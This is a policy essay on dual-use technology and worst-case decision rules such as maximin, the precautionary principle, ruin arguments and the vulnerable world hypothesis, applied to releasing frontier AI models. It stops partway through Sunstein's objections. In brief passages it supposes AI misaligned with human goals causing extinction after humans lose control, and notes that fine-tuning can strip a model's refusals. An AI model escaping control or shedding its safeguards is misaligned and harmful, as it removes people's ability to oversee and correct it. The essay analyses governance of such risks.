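# Dual-use technologies and worst-case planning in AI governance

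## Dual use, uncertainty and the decision to be made

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. Standard examples are nuclear materials, cryptography, pathogen research and, more recently, general-purpose AI models. A rule that blocks the harmful uses usually blocks some of the beneficial ones too, so whoever governs the technology has to decide how much benefit to give up for how much protection. This decision becomes hard when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can say with confidence how likely it is. There are five broad positions on what to do in that case: plan around the worst case, give bad outcomes extra weight, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis, permit first and build resilience, or prepare now and restrict only on evidence. Their supporters disagree partly about the facts and partly about how to decide when the facts are unknown.

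### Two senses of dual use

In export control, "dual use" has a fairly narrow meaning. The section of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules titled *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, as summarised in its legal database EUR-Lex, covers items with both civil and military uses and expressly includes software and technology. The EU's control list runs from nuclear materials through lasers and computers to information security. Exporters applying for authorisation must disclose the end-user, the destination country and the end-use, because regulators cannot tell from the item alone how the buyer intends to use it. The EU also requires authorisation for surveillance software likely to be used for internal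 repression, even if no military is involved.

The wider sense of dual use, which contrasts benefit with harm of any kind, developed in the life sciences. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* traces the change to an influential 2004 US report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Earlier policies had tried to stop the spread of equipment and materials, while the 2004 report treated research itself as the concern. In *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2008) attribute the dilemma to the fact that the same research can serve both good and harmful purposes. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* counts any unethical or malicious application, civilian or military, as misuse. Writers on AI mostly mean this wider sense, since a fraud campaign or an attack on a hospital's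 computers does harm without any military purpose.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas breaks the problem into parts. A dual-use problem exists, according to Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, when four conditions hold:

1. An agent faces a choice between two or more alternatives that affect the production or spread of some scientific output, such as a piece of knowledge or a physical technology.
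2. Other people could use that output in good and in bad ways.
3. Any alternative that makes the good use more likely also makes the bad use more likely.
4. Given this trade-off and whatever other moral considerations apply, it is unclear which alternative is right.

The dilemma depends mainly on the third condition, because a developer who could remove the harmful use and leave the rest intact would face only an engineering task. Douglas gives the example of a scientist in 2030 who discovers a cheap way to make synthetic viruses on obsolete benchtop machines. Publishing the method would give poor countries access to new treatments, but it would also let one malevolent person with one machine make enough vaccine-resistant smallpox to devastate humanity. The scientist cannot publish to doctors alone. Partial publication or restricted circulation may not resolve the dilemma since, as Douglas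 points out, an intermediate option can involve the same trade-off, with less harm but also less benefit.

### What is unusual about a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. It loses that status when better models overtake it, even though it is as capable as before. Training produces a large file of numerical parameters, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and then run or alter the model, and nobody can undo the release.

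Such a model has a wider range of uses than a controlled chemical or a machine tool. It can write software, explain biochemistry and draft letters, and it uses the same skill to find a flaw in a program whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) traces the risk from frontier models to their capabilities, but it treats capability as only an imperfect proxy for risk. Measuring what a model can do does not establish who will use it or what obstacles they will face.

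Copying a model also costs almost nothing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that once a developer has published a model openly, any internet user with suitable hardware can copy and use it, and that thieves can take a model even before its developer deploys it. Hardware does limit use, since frontier models tend to need advanced chips, which most users access through cloud services. The paper calls open release an important public good because it makes advanced AI cheaper, but still argues for holding back potentially dangerous capabilities until they can be deployed safely. It compares this to the way security researchers keep a software vulnerability quiet until the company responsible has had time to issue a patch.

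Developers may also not know everything a model can do when they release it. Engineers specify what a centrifuge does before they build it, but developers find out what a frontier model can do after training it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, in some cases until long after deployment. People can also deliberately enhance a dangerous capability. If the weights are open, someone may discover the capability when copies are already on machines the developer cannot reach.

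A developer or a government that wants to limit access can act at five points:

- Training. A government can control who trains a highly capable model, for instance through the computing power that training consumes. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that this gets harder with time, as more and more actors can reproduce a dangerous capability with less and less computing power.
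- Weights. A developer can publish the weights, keep them, or choose something in between. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes downloads for credentialed researchers only, after the pattern of biomedical repositories such as the UK Biobank, and sandboxes in which researchers work with a model without touching its weights.
- Interface. A developer can keep the weights and answer requests over a network connection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes plans to cap the number of requests and to restrict fine-tuning, the further training by which a customer could weaken a model's refusals.
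- User. A developer can check identities or admit only organisations that it has vetted. The same review quotes a plan for identity checks on users with high output needs.
- Use. Terms of service and built-in refusals limit what an admitted user may do. Outside the model, governments can watch the other inputs that an attacker needs, which *Increased Compute Efficiency* recommends for the period after dangerous capabilities have spread.

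These controls depend on one another. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a private copy without interface limits or user checks, so most of the remaining control comes from oversight of the other inputs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) therefore proposes tightening several controls together as capability rises. Its lowest tier, for education, allows open weights and anonymous use. Its middle tier requires registration, identification and usage terms scaled to capability. In the top tier, only vetted organisations get access, for approved purposes, and the public cannot download the weights. Listing such controls in a policy does not show that they work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of zero for proof that its containment measures would suffice.

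### Kinds of uncertainty

Each of those controls has drawbacks, and its worth depends on how likely the harm is without it. People can be uncertain about that likelihood in different ways. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people used the word "risk" both for chances they could measure and for chances they could not. Later writers have refined his division, and it is now useful to distinguish four cases.

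In the technical sense, a decision involves risk when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as in roulette.

Under bounded uncertainty, the decision-maker knows only that a probability lies within some range. Suppose a chemical kills between one in 40,000 and one in 20,000 of the people exposed to it, and 10 million people are exposed. The expected death toll is then between 250 and 500, and there is no evidence that any figure in that range is more likely than another.

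Under Knightian uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. For example, a person draws a ball from an urn of 250 blue and green balls without knowing how many there are of each color. A blue ball wins $1,000, and a green one loses $1,000.

Ignorance is worse, because the outcome that matters is not among those being considered. When manufacturers first put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators, it had not occurred to them that the chemicals might damage the ozone layer, so they could not assign that outcome even a low probability.

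The middle cases have no sharp boundaries. A probability known to lie between 1.99% and 2% is risk for all practical purposes, and one known only to lie between 1% and 99% is close to Knightian uncertainty. The classification matters because decision rules need different inputs. A rule that multiplies each outcome by its probability needs those probabilities, or at least narrow ranges for them. A rule that considers only how bad the outcomes are doesn't need probabilities, but it still needs a complete list of outcomes, so neither rule works under ignorance. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, rejected Knight's distinction because they held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a political scientist, if pressed, would give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that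 nobody would act on it.

Evidence can also turn ignorance into uncertainty and later into measurable risk, which is a legitimate reason to wait. The version of the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis in force until 2023 accepted that an agency might defer a decision while it gathered data, but added that delay also has costs.

### Precaution and the timing of control

The precautionary principle has several versions, each a response to the argument for waiting. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, a state facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. A government can still decline to act because the threat is minor or the measure costs too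 much, and states need only apply the approach "according to their capabilities".

In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, who produced a strong form of the precautionary principle. Their statement, recorded in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It adds that the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Unlike the Rio Declaration, it does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It does call for an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action, so it is not quite the blanket prohibition that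 some critics describe.

Many versions fall between the two. In 2002 the legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted them into four types. The mildest holds only that uncertainty does not rule out regulation. The second requires a margin of safety. The third requires the best available technology unless the activity's proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk, and the strictest prohibits the activity until the proponent shows this.

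Both texts concern the environment and health, so applying them to AI extends their scope. Under the weak form, a government worried about a model's effect on cyberattacks need not wait for proof before requiring an affordable safeguard. Under the strong form, by contrast, the developer has to show that the model is safe before releasing it, and the Wingspread statement does not specify how much evidence would be enough. If dangerous capabilities can surface long after deployment, a demanding standard of proof would amount to a ban on release, while a lenient one would allow the unexpected dangers that the principle is meant to prevent.

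David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can easily change its course but cannot yet foresee its effects. Later the effects are plain, but people and industries have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma, an information problem followed by a problem of power. Collingridge recommended proceeding by trial and error, in small steps and with flexible designs, and avoiding technologies that do not allow correction.

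An open-weight release brings the second half of the dilemma forward to the day of publication, because the developer loses the ability to withdraw the model before wide use has revealed what it can do. A restricted release preserves that ability for longer, but the developer will probably learn less from a few hundred vetted users, who would find fewer surprises, good or bad, than the general public.

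### The release example

A small invented case helps to compare the rules that people propose for such decisions. Douglas used one about a research project that might yield a vaccine saving 5,000 lives or an attack killing 100,000 people. In the case used here, a decision-maker has a new frontier model and can either release it to everyone or restrict it to vetted users. Either defenders keep up with the new capabilities, or attackers gain the advantage. Let p be the probability that attackers gain the advantage, so defenders keep up with probability 1 − p.

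| | Defenders keep up (probability 1 − p) | Attackers gain the advantage (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Release to all | +100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict to vetted users | +40 | −50 |

The numbers are invented rather than estimated, and they represent total value to society in an arbitrary unit. Restriction yields 40 instead of 100 in the good case because many people who would have used the model well never get it. It still loses 50 in the bad case because vetters make mistakes, thieves steal weights, and other developers may build something similar.

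The table leaves out intermediate options, such as releasing in stages or publishing a weaker version. It also keeps p the same whichever option the decision-maker takes, though wide release might change it. Wide release could raise p by equipping attackers, or lower it by letting many more defenders find and repair weaknesses. Much of the dispute over open weights is about which of these effects is larger.

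## The case for planning around the worst case

Advice to assume the worst can mean two different things. In contingency planning, a government or company prepares a response to the worst case but does not base its decisions about what to permit on that case. A city below a dam may draw up and rehearse an evacuation plan but still let the dam operate. Under the more demanding worst-case rule, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. A city that applied this rule might well drain the reservoir.

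The release example shows how accepting contingency planning differs from following the worst-case rule. Suppose a contingency plan costs 3 units and would cut the loss from a general release, if attackers gain the advantage, from 1,000 to 400. Someone who weighs losses by their probability would adopt the plan if p were above 1 in 200, because 600 × 1/200 = 3, and might then release the model to everyone. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would still restrict the model, because a loss of about 400 is far worse than a loss of 50. A person can therefore consistently accept contingency planning and reject the worst-case rule, just as someone can keep a fire extinguisher and still use a gas stove. The worst-case rule can also demand a much larger sacrifice. A contingency plan mostly takes staff time and equipment, while following the rule can mean giving up most of the technology's benefit.

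### Maximin and the conditions for using it

Decision theorists call the worst-case rule maximin, because it maximises the minimum. The decision-maker finds the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. In the release example, the worst outcome is −1,000 for releasing the model to all and −50 for restricting it, so maximin favours restriction. The calculation doesn't use p, so the answer is the same whether p is one half or one in a million. At one in a million, restriction would leave society 60 units worse off in 999,999 cases out of a million. Maximin favours release only if p is exactly zero, because the bad column then drops out of the table.

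Maximin also ignores most of the payoffs. A follower of maximin would still restrict the model if a general release were worth a million units in the good case instead of 100, or if the worst outcome of release were −51 instead of −1,000. Few people would want to follow the rule in either case, and its best-known defender did not recommend it for general use.

That defender was the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they should attend to how the worst-off would fare. He regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for unusual situations with three features:

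- The person choosing has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care very little, if at all, about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they would reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the argument for maximin was strongest when a situation had all three features to a high degree.

These conditions rule out most of the odd results above. A good outcome worth a million units breaks the condition on gains, because the extra value is not trivial. A worst outcome of −51 breaks the condition on unacceptable outcomes, because it is barely worse than the −50 that restriction might bring. And if nobody has a reliable figure for p, omitting p is not a flaw in maximin.

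The release example is less clear with its original numbers. A loss of 1,000 is plausibly unacceptable, and we can suppose that p is unknown. But whether the decision-maker should care little about the 60 units lost through restriction depends on what those units are. The condition on gains probably holds if they are slightly better office software, but probably doesn't if they are medicines that would reach patients several years earlier. The guaranteed minimum is also a loss of 50, whereas Rawls had in mind one that people would find satisfactory in itself.

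*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity-aversion (a dislike of unknown probabilities) does. On this view, someone could reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. The paper also describes versions of the argument that pay more attention to worst cases but still consider other outcomes.

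### From Rawls to public policy

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). By then the precautionary principle was widespread, but there was no agreed definition of it or criteria for using it. Gardiner proposed a core version, under which a society should take precautions against the worst case whenever a problem meets all three of Rawls's conditions.

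His example is a choice between two options. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, and most people would probably agree, since an extra $50 hardly matters next to being shot. But their choice depends heavily on the details. Many people would take A if they knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million. If the reward under A were treatment for their dying child, a reasonable person might take it without knowing the odds.

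Gardiner also required that the threats be realistic. Otherwise, any imaginable disaster would be enough to justify precautions. Opponents could also imagine disasters that follow from the precautions. For instance, restricting a model might prevent it from finding the vaccine for a plague that then ends humanity. Extinction would then be the worst outcome whether or not the model was restricted, so maximin would not favor either option.

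The requirement makes the principle more sensible, but it also reintroduces probability, because calling a threat realistic means judging, at least roughly, that its probability is not negligible. In the release example, Gardiner's principle therefore favours restriction only when p is above some threshold greater than zero, and people who disagree about the threshold will disagree about the decision.

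Gardiner thought climate change was a good candidate because the climate system is too complex for reliable estimates of the size and timing of the damage, which could be catastrophic. On the condition about gains, he argued that the cost of stabilising emissions, though large in absolute terms, was manageable for the world economy. This test is looser than Rawls's, because a society can often manage without things it values a great deal. The two tests may well lead to opposite conclusions about frontier AI. A rich country could manage without public access to the newest model, but it might still lose a lot of useful research and cheaper services.

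Elster, writing about nuclear power in 1983, applied a stricter test than either. When the options have equally good best outcomes, he recommended acting as if the worst were bound to happen. In the release example, the best outcomes are 100 and 40, so his argument would not support maximin. Others have doubted that a single rule lies behind precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) draws on a few practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does.

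### Repeated risks and ruin

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. A different argument for extreme caution applies even if the probability of disaster is known and small, provided that people take the risk many times. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, and four co-authors set it out in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle and genetically modified crops. They distinguish losses a system can recover from, such as a person losing half their savings, from ruin, a loss that ends the process, such as the extinction of a species.

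If each exposure carries an independent chance q of ruin, the probability of surviving n exposures is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small q is. Suppose, with invented figures, that every release of a frontier model carried a one in 1,000 chance of irrecoverable disaster and the industry made 50 releases a year. The chance of ruin would be about 5% after one year, 39% after ten years and 92% after fifty. A regulator who considered each release separately would see a 99.9% chance of safety every time and might approve them all.

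An average can hide a high chance of ruin. If many gamblers bet everything they have in each round, with a 99% chance of gaining 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything, their average wealth is expected to rise by 8.9% a round. After 500 rounds, about 99.3% of them will have nothing, and the average will be high only because the few survivors are extraordinarily rich. Humanity has only one history, so a good average across many imaginary histories is little comfort if most of them end in ruin.

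Taleb and his co-authors reserved precaution for irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They put genetically modified crops in that class but not nuclear power, whose harms they considered more limited and better understood. By the same test, an AI model that helps criminals commit fraud calls for ordinary risk management, even if the losses are large, while one that would help someone start an uncontrollable pandemic might call for precaution.

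The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on q staying above some fixed level. If q began at 1% and safeguards halved it with every release, the total chance of ruin would stay below 2% however many releases followed. The trial and error that Collingridge recommended could lower q in this way, although a society can learn only from failures it survives. A good safety record is also weak evidence that q is low. With a one in 1,000 chance of ruin per year, thirty years would pass without disaster 97% of the time. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially since the 1990s without any such disaster, but this does little to settle whether Taleb and his co-authors were right about the crops.

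The argument also cannot require every risk to be zero, because restriction carries some risk too, as in the release example. It gives a regulator reason to limit total risk over time and to judge each release by how much of that limit it uses. This could mean fewer releases or much safer ones. It would not necessarily mean restricting a particular model, whereas maximin requires restriction for any p above zero.

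### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, extends the worry about repeated exposure from single technologies to invention in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mostly by luck, and he points out that people can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

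Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to solve problems that require global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, such that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

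Bostrom illustrates the case for worst-case planning with an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear explosive from common materials. If only one person in ten million wanted to use such a weapon, about 800 people in a population of eight billion would. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models. Releasing a model with a dangerous capability would give that capability to all 800 along with everyone else, and the developer could not take it back. But this worry is serious only if the model by itself removes most of the obstacles to mass harm. If an attacker also needs rare materials, a laboratory and years of practice, the analogy is much weaker.

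Bostrom discusses four ways to make a vulnerable world safer: slowing or redirecting technological development, changing the distribution of people's motives, building very effective preventive policing and strengthening global governance. He doubts that the first two could do enough in general. Preventive policing effective enough to stop every would-be attacker might require close surveillance of everyone, and he acknowledges that a despotic government could abuse that power. This matters for anyone who wants to combine the hypothesis with maximin, because if restriction requires universal surveillance, permanent tyranny becomes one of its possible outcomes, and restriction may no longer have the least bad worst case.

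Nick Bostrom does not claim that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that the available evidence gives nobody good grounds for confidence that it is false. Even so, the hypothesis weakens one common reason for optimism. Humanity's survival so far is fairly weak evidence that it will survive its next invention, if a single invention could be disastrous enough to end civilization.

### Maximin as an argument for regulating AI

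Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, explicitly applies maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He was replying to critics who held that governments should not act on catastrophic AI risks that nobody can quantify. He argues that when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the approach with the best worst-case outcome. By this rule, regulation that meaningfully reduces the risk is better than waiting for more precise figures. As evidence that the risk is nontrivial, he cites a survey in which most AI experts put the probability of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, though the value of such estimates is disputed.

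Tokson also defends the estimates, which weakens the case for maximin. He divides the extinction scenario into three parts: the development of AI more capable than people, a failure to align that AI with human goals, and the extinction of a species displaced by a more capable one. Each part has some precedent. Game-playing programs have beaten the best humans, AI systems have followed their instructions in unwanted ways, and invasive animals have wiped out native ones. An estimator can assign a probability to each part and multiply them. But the better this procedure works, the less reason there is to use maximin, which Rawls reserved for cases without reliable probabilities. A regulator who trusted a figure of 10% could weigh that risk against the benefits of AI.

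The two halves of Tokson's argument fit together better if the estimates serve only to show that the threat is realistic, as Gardiner requires. They may be good enough for that but too rough for a calculation. This position seems defensible and may be what he intends.

His argument fits the condition on gains less well, because Tokson does not claim that society would lose little by restricting AI. He accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it would impede probably outweigh the harms. A strict follower of maximin could not accept this, because the rule ignores the size of the forgone benefits. His argument therefore mainly establishes that uncertainty alone is no reason to leave a technology unregulated, which is a weaker claim than maximin and much easier to defend.

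The measure Tokson supports is also modest. He describes SB 1047, a California bill for developers of frontier models, as a small step in the right direction. The bill would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" such as mass casualties, and to take reasonable care over safeguards (terms quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, less than two weeks after Tokson's article appeared. Opponents argued that it would discourage research and make AI business in California too risky. If they overstated these effects, a law of this kind comes fairly close to meeting Rawls's condition on gains. But most other decision rules would then support it too, so it does little to show that anyone needs maximin. Banning open-weight releases or halting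 training would give up far more, and Tokson's argument does not show that society should care little about that loss.

### A duty under international law

Tokson argues that governments may act on uncertain risks. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges them to. They worry mainly about human extinction after people lose control of an AI system, and less about misuse. But they mention the dual-use problem in passing, remarking that organised human life would probably not have survived the 20th century if people could have built nuclear weapons in a basement from cheap materials.

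Their argument begins with the precautionary principle. It started in environmental law, but treaties and courts have since applied it to food safety, chemicals and public health. The authors conclude that it is now a general principle of international law. They hold that the warnings of many leading AI experts are enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to a state's duty of due diligence. It held that the duty applies when the scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

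Druzin and colleagues also argue from the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if they are not imminent. In a case against Australia, the Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. Human rights law does not yet bind AI companies directly, so Druzin and colleagues argue that the state must assess the risks and regulate the companies. Drawing on European human rights cases about dangerous activities, they say this includes rules on licensing, security and supervision.

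The law is less settled than the article's conclusion suggests, and the article cites much of the contrary authority. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. The Human Rights Committee has explicitly endorsed precaution, but in the context of the environment. The article is therefore better read as a case for extending existing law to AI than as a description of duties that states already accept.

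The weakest part of the argument is its treatment of benefits. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective measures", and Druzin and colleagues insist that this is different from cost-benefit analysis. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given goal, whether or not the goal is worth the cost. They rely here on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, otherwise a sharp critic of the precautionary principle. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks without assignable probabilities, and suggested that regulators facing such risks might do best to follow maximin. He has since put much more weight on the costs of following maximin.

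Druzin and colleagues leave out cost-benefit analysis, and with it Rawls's condition on gains. A state could meet their test by finding the cheapest way to stop AI development, regardless of the benefits it gave up. Some of those benefits fall under the same right to life. The article cites a recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, that states use AI to improve health and protect life, including against disease outbreaks. A state that blocked such uses would be reducing a threat to some lives by accepting a threat to others, so it could hardly claim to care little about the benefits it had lost.

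How much this matters depends on the regulation. The article doesn't specify what form it should take, and a duty to assess risks, license the most dangerous projects and supervise them need not be very burdensome. But the article also says that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. Like a strict reading of the Wingspread statement, this would amount to a ban on most releases. If AI's benefits are large, this proposal plainly fails the condition on gains.

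### Preparing for an AI crisis

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for contingency planning in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. They begin with crises that overturned the plans of earlier US presidents, including the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly had not planned for the most difficult forms the events might take, and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause greater disruption, especially if companies achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual work.

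Chorev and Predd say that nobody can know how AI will develop and that policymakers should compare strategies with humility. They want Washington to prepare for difficult trade-offs and geopolitical shifts, and to identify practical steps it can take now to reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". They include competitiveness because they want plans that would be useful whether AI turns out to be dangerous, disappointing or enormously profitable. They do not ask the government to follow maximin and choose its AI policy by its worst possible outcome, which would give it no reason to pursue competitiveness unless doing so improved the worst case.

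RAND, a US policy research institute, has been running exercises that illustrate some of this preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series called Day After AGI, in which participants face an acute crisis for national or economic security and work out its implications, guided by a simulated National Security Advisor. In one exercise from the series, reported by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), four groups played a committee of senior national security officials and had to recommend a government response to a "robot insurgency". Such exercises can reveal missing powers or plans, but they don't provide evidence about how likely the crisis is, and the designers choose the crisis.

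RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also asks which "no regret" investments would benefit society even if no new AI risk appeared. Rawls's condition on gains is little obstacle to such measures, because a government can rehearse a response or strengthen a power grid without withholding a model from anyone. Two later proposals make the same appeal to policymakers who don't want to slow the industry. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents managing AI threats as part of a pro-innovation policy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to deter AI-fuelled conflict by increasing resilience without disrupting American technological progress.

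There is a little evidence that advance planning helps. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a memo written for an event in early 2026, urges people in AI policy to prepare detailed plans for when a crisis suddenly makes the subject urgent. According to a note added later, some people found planning inspired by the memo very helpful in responding to a smaller crisis involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This evidence is weak because it is informal testimony from the memo's own readers and lacks details of what they did differently.

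Supporters of the worst-case rule can reasonably reply that contingency planning helps only against harm that a response can still contain. A government that has rehearsed its response to a cyberattack may restore hospitals faster and distribute software fixes in days instead of weeks, but it can't recall an open-weight model from the attackers' computers. If a released model helped someone start a pandemic that no vaccine or quarantine could stop, only a different decision before release could have prevented it.

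## Objections to the worst-case rule, and the replies

### Risks on every side

Restricting a model before release may prevent a harm that no later response could contain, but the restriction can also do harm. Sunstein (2002) bases his objection to strong precaution on this point in *The Paralyzing Principle*. He accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, and thinks no reasonable person could object to them. He rejects the view that regulators must act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. He argues that every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk, so a principle that forbids possible risks forbids every option and gives regulators no guidance.

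Regulation can add to risk by withholding benefits. Lengthy testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. Regulation can also push people towards a dangerous substitute, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. The expense may also cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one additional death for every $7 million to $50 million that regulation costs, though he notes that researchers dispute both the effect and its causes.

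His example is a proposal to cut the limit on arsenic in US drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100. By pessimistic estimates, the expense alone might cause up to 30 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher costs would drive people from local water systems to contaminated private wells.

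Sunstein thinks many people feel guided by the principle, even though it gives no guidance, because they notice only some of the risks. People mind losses more than missed gains, fear new dangers more than familiar ones, and react to how bad an outcome is without asking how likely it is. He thinks some people's precautions during the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, such as extra driving, increased their risk.

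Maximin is less vulnerable to this objection than a principle that forbids any possible harm, because it compares how bad the worst outcomes are. In the release example, it selects restriction, since −50 is better than −1,000. But suppose a rival developer reaches the same capability while most defenders, who have had no access to the restricted model, are unprepared. The worst outcome of restriction would then also be −1,000, and maximin would no longer favour it.

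This is a strange result if the rival is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the rival succeeds in only one in twenty of the cases in which attackers gain the advantage, and restriction loses the usual 50 units in the rest. Across all the cases in which attackers gain the advantage, restriction would lose about 98 units on average, compared with 1,000 under general release. Maximin would still rank the two options equally. If the worst outcome under restriction were −1,001, maximin would even favor release, however unlikely that outcome was.

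Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic doesn't help here, because a rival could realistically catch up. A better reply for proponents of maximin is to change the options. A developer could restrict the model and also give defenders early access, so that they are ready when a rival catches up. If this works, the worst outcome of restriction returns to about −50 and maximin favours it again. The objection doesn't refute the rule, but it does mean that applying the rule to a restriction requires examining how the restriction might fail.

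### Four objections under Knightian uncertainty

Sunstein mentions maximin only briefly in his 2002 article. He complains that people invoke the precautionary principle even when they know the probabilities, and argues that anyone who means maximin should defend it under that name. He later defended maximin himself for cases of Knightian uncertainty, and considered four objections to it, from weakest to strongest.

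Some critics dismiss the rule as trivial, because a society that can remove an unquantified danger of catastrophe for $1 should obviously pay, and hardly needs a decision rule to work that out. Rawls's condition on gains seems to limit maximin to cases of roughly this kind. Sunstein largely concedes the point and adds that regulators rarely face such easy choices. Nations that followed maximin on climate change would spend enormous sums immediately, and higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment. Eliminating every pandemic risk might require people to stay at home day after day. Likewise, he argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate very large gains in wealth, health and safety. Maximin is therefore interesting mainly if it can justify expensive precautions, but a regulator who uses it that way has to abandon the condition on gains.

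Economists raised a different objection to Rawls, that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Richard Musgrave argued in 1974 that people may well accept a lower guaranteed minimum for larger gains, even when the stakes are high. The objection is convincing when the probabilities are known. If p in the release example is one in a million, only someone willing to give up almost any benefit for safety would choose restriction.

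Sunstein replies that the charge depends on probabilities, which are missing under Knightian uncertainty. Nobody can call a precaution absurdly expensive for the risk it removes without some idea of the size of the risk. He accepts, however, that the charge can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that the chance of a terrible outcome is only between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin could still require them to eliminate it at any cost. His defence is sound, but regulators would lose their reason to follow maximin as soon as they learned that the probability was below some low ceiling.

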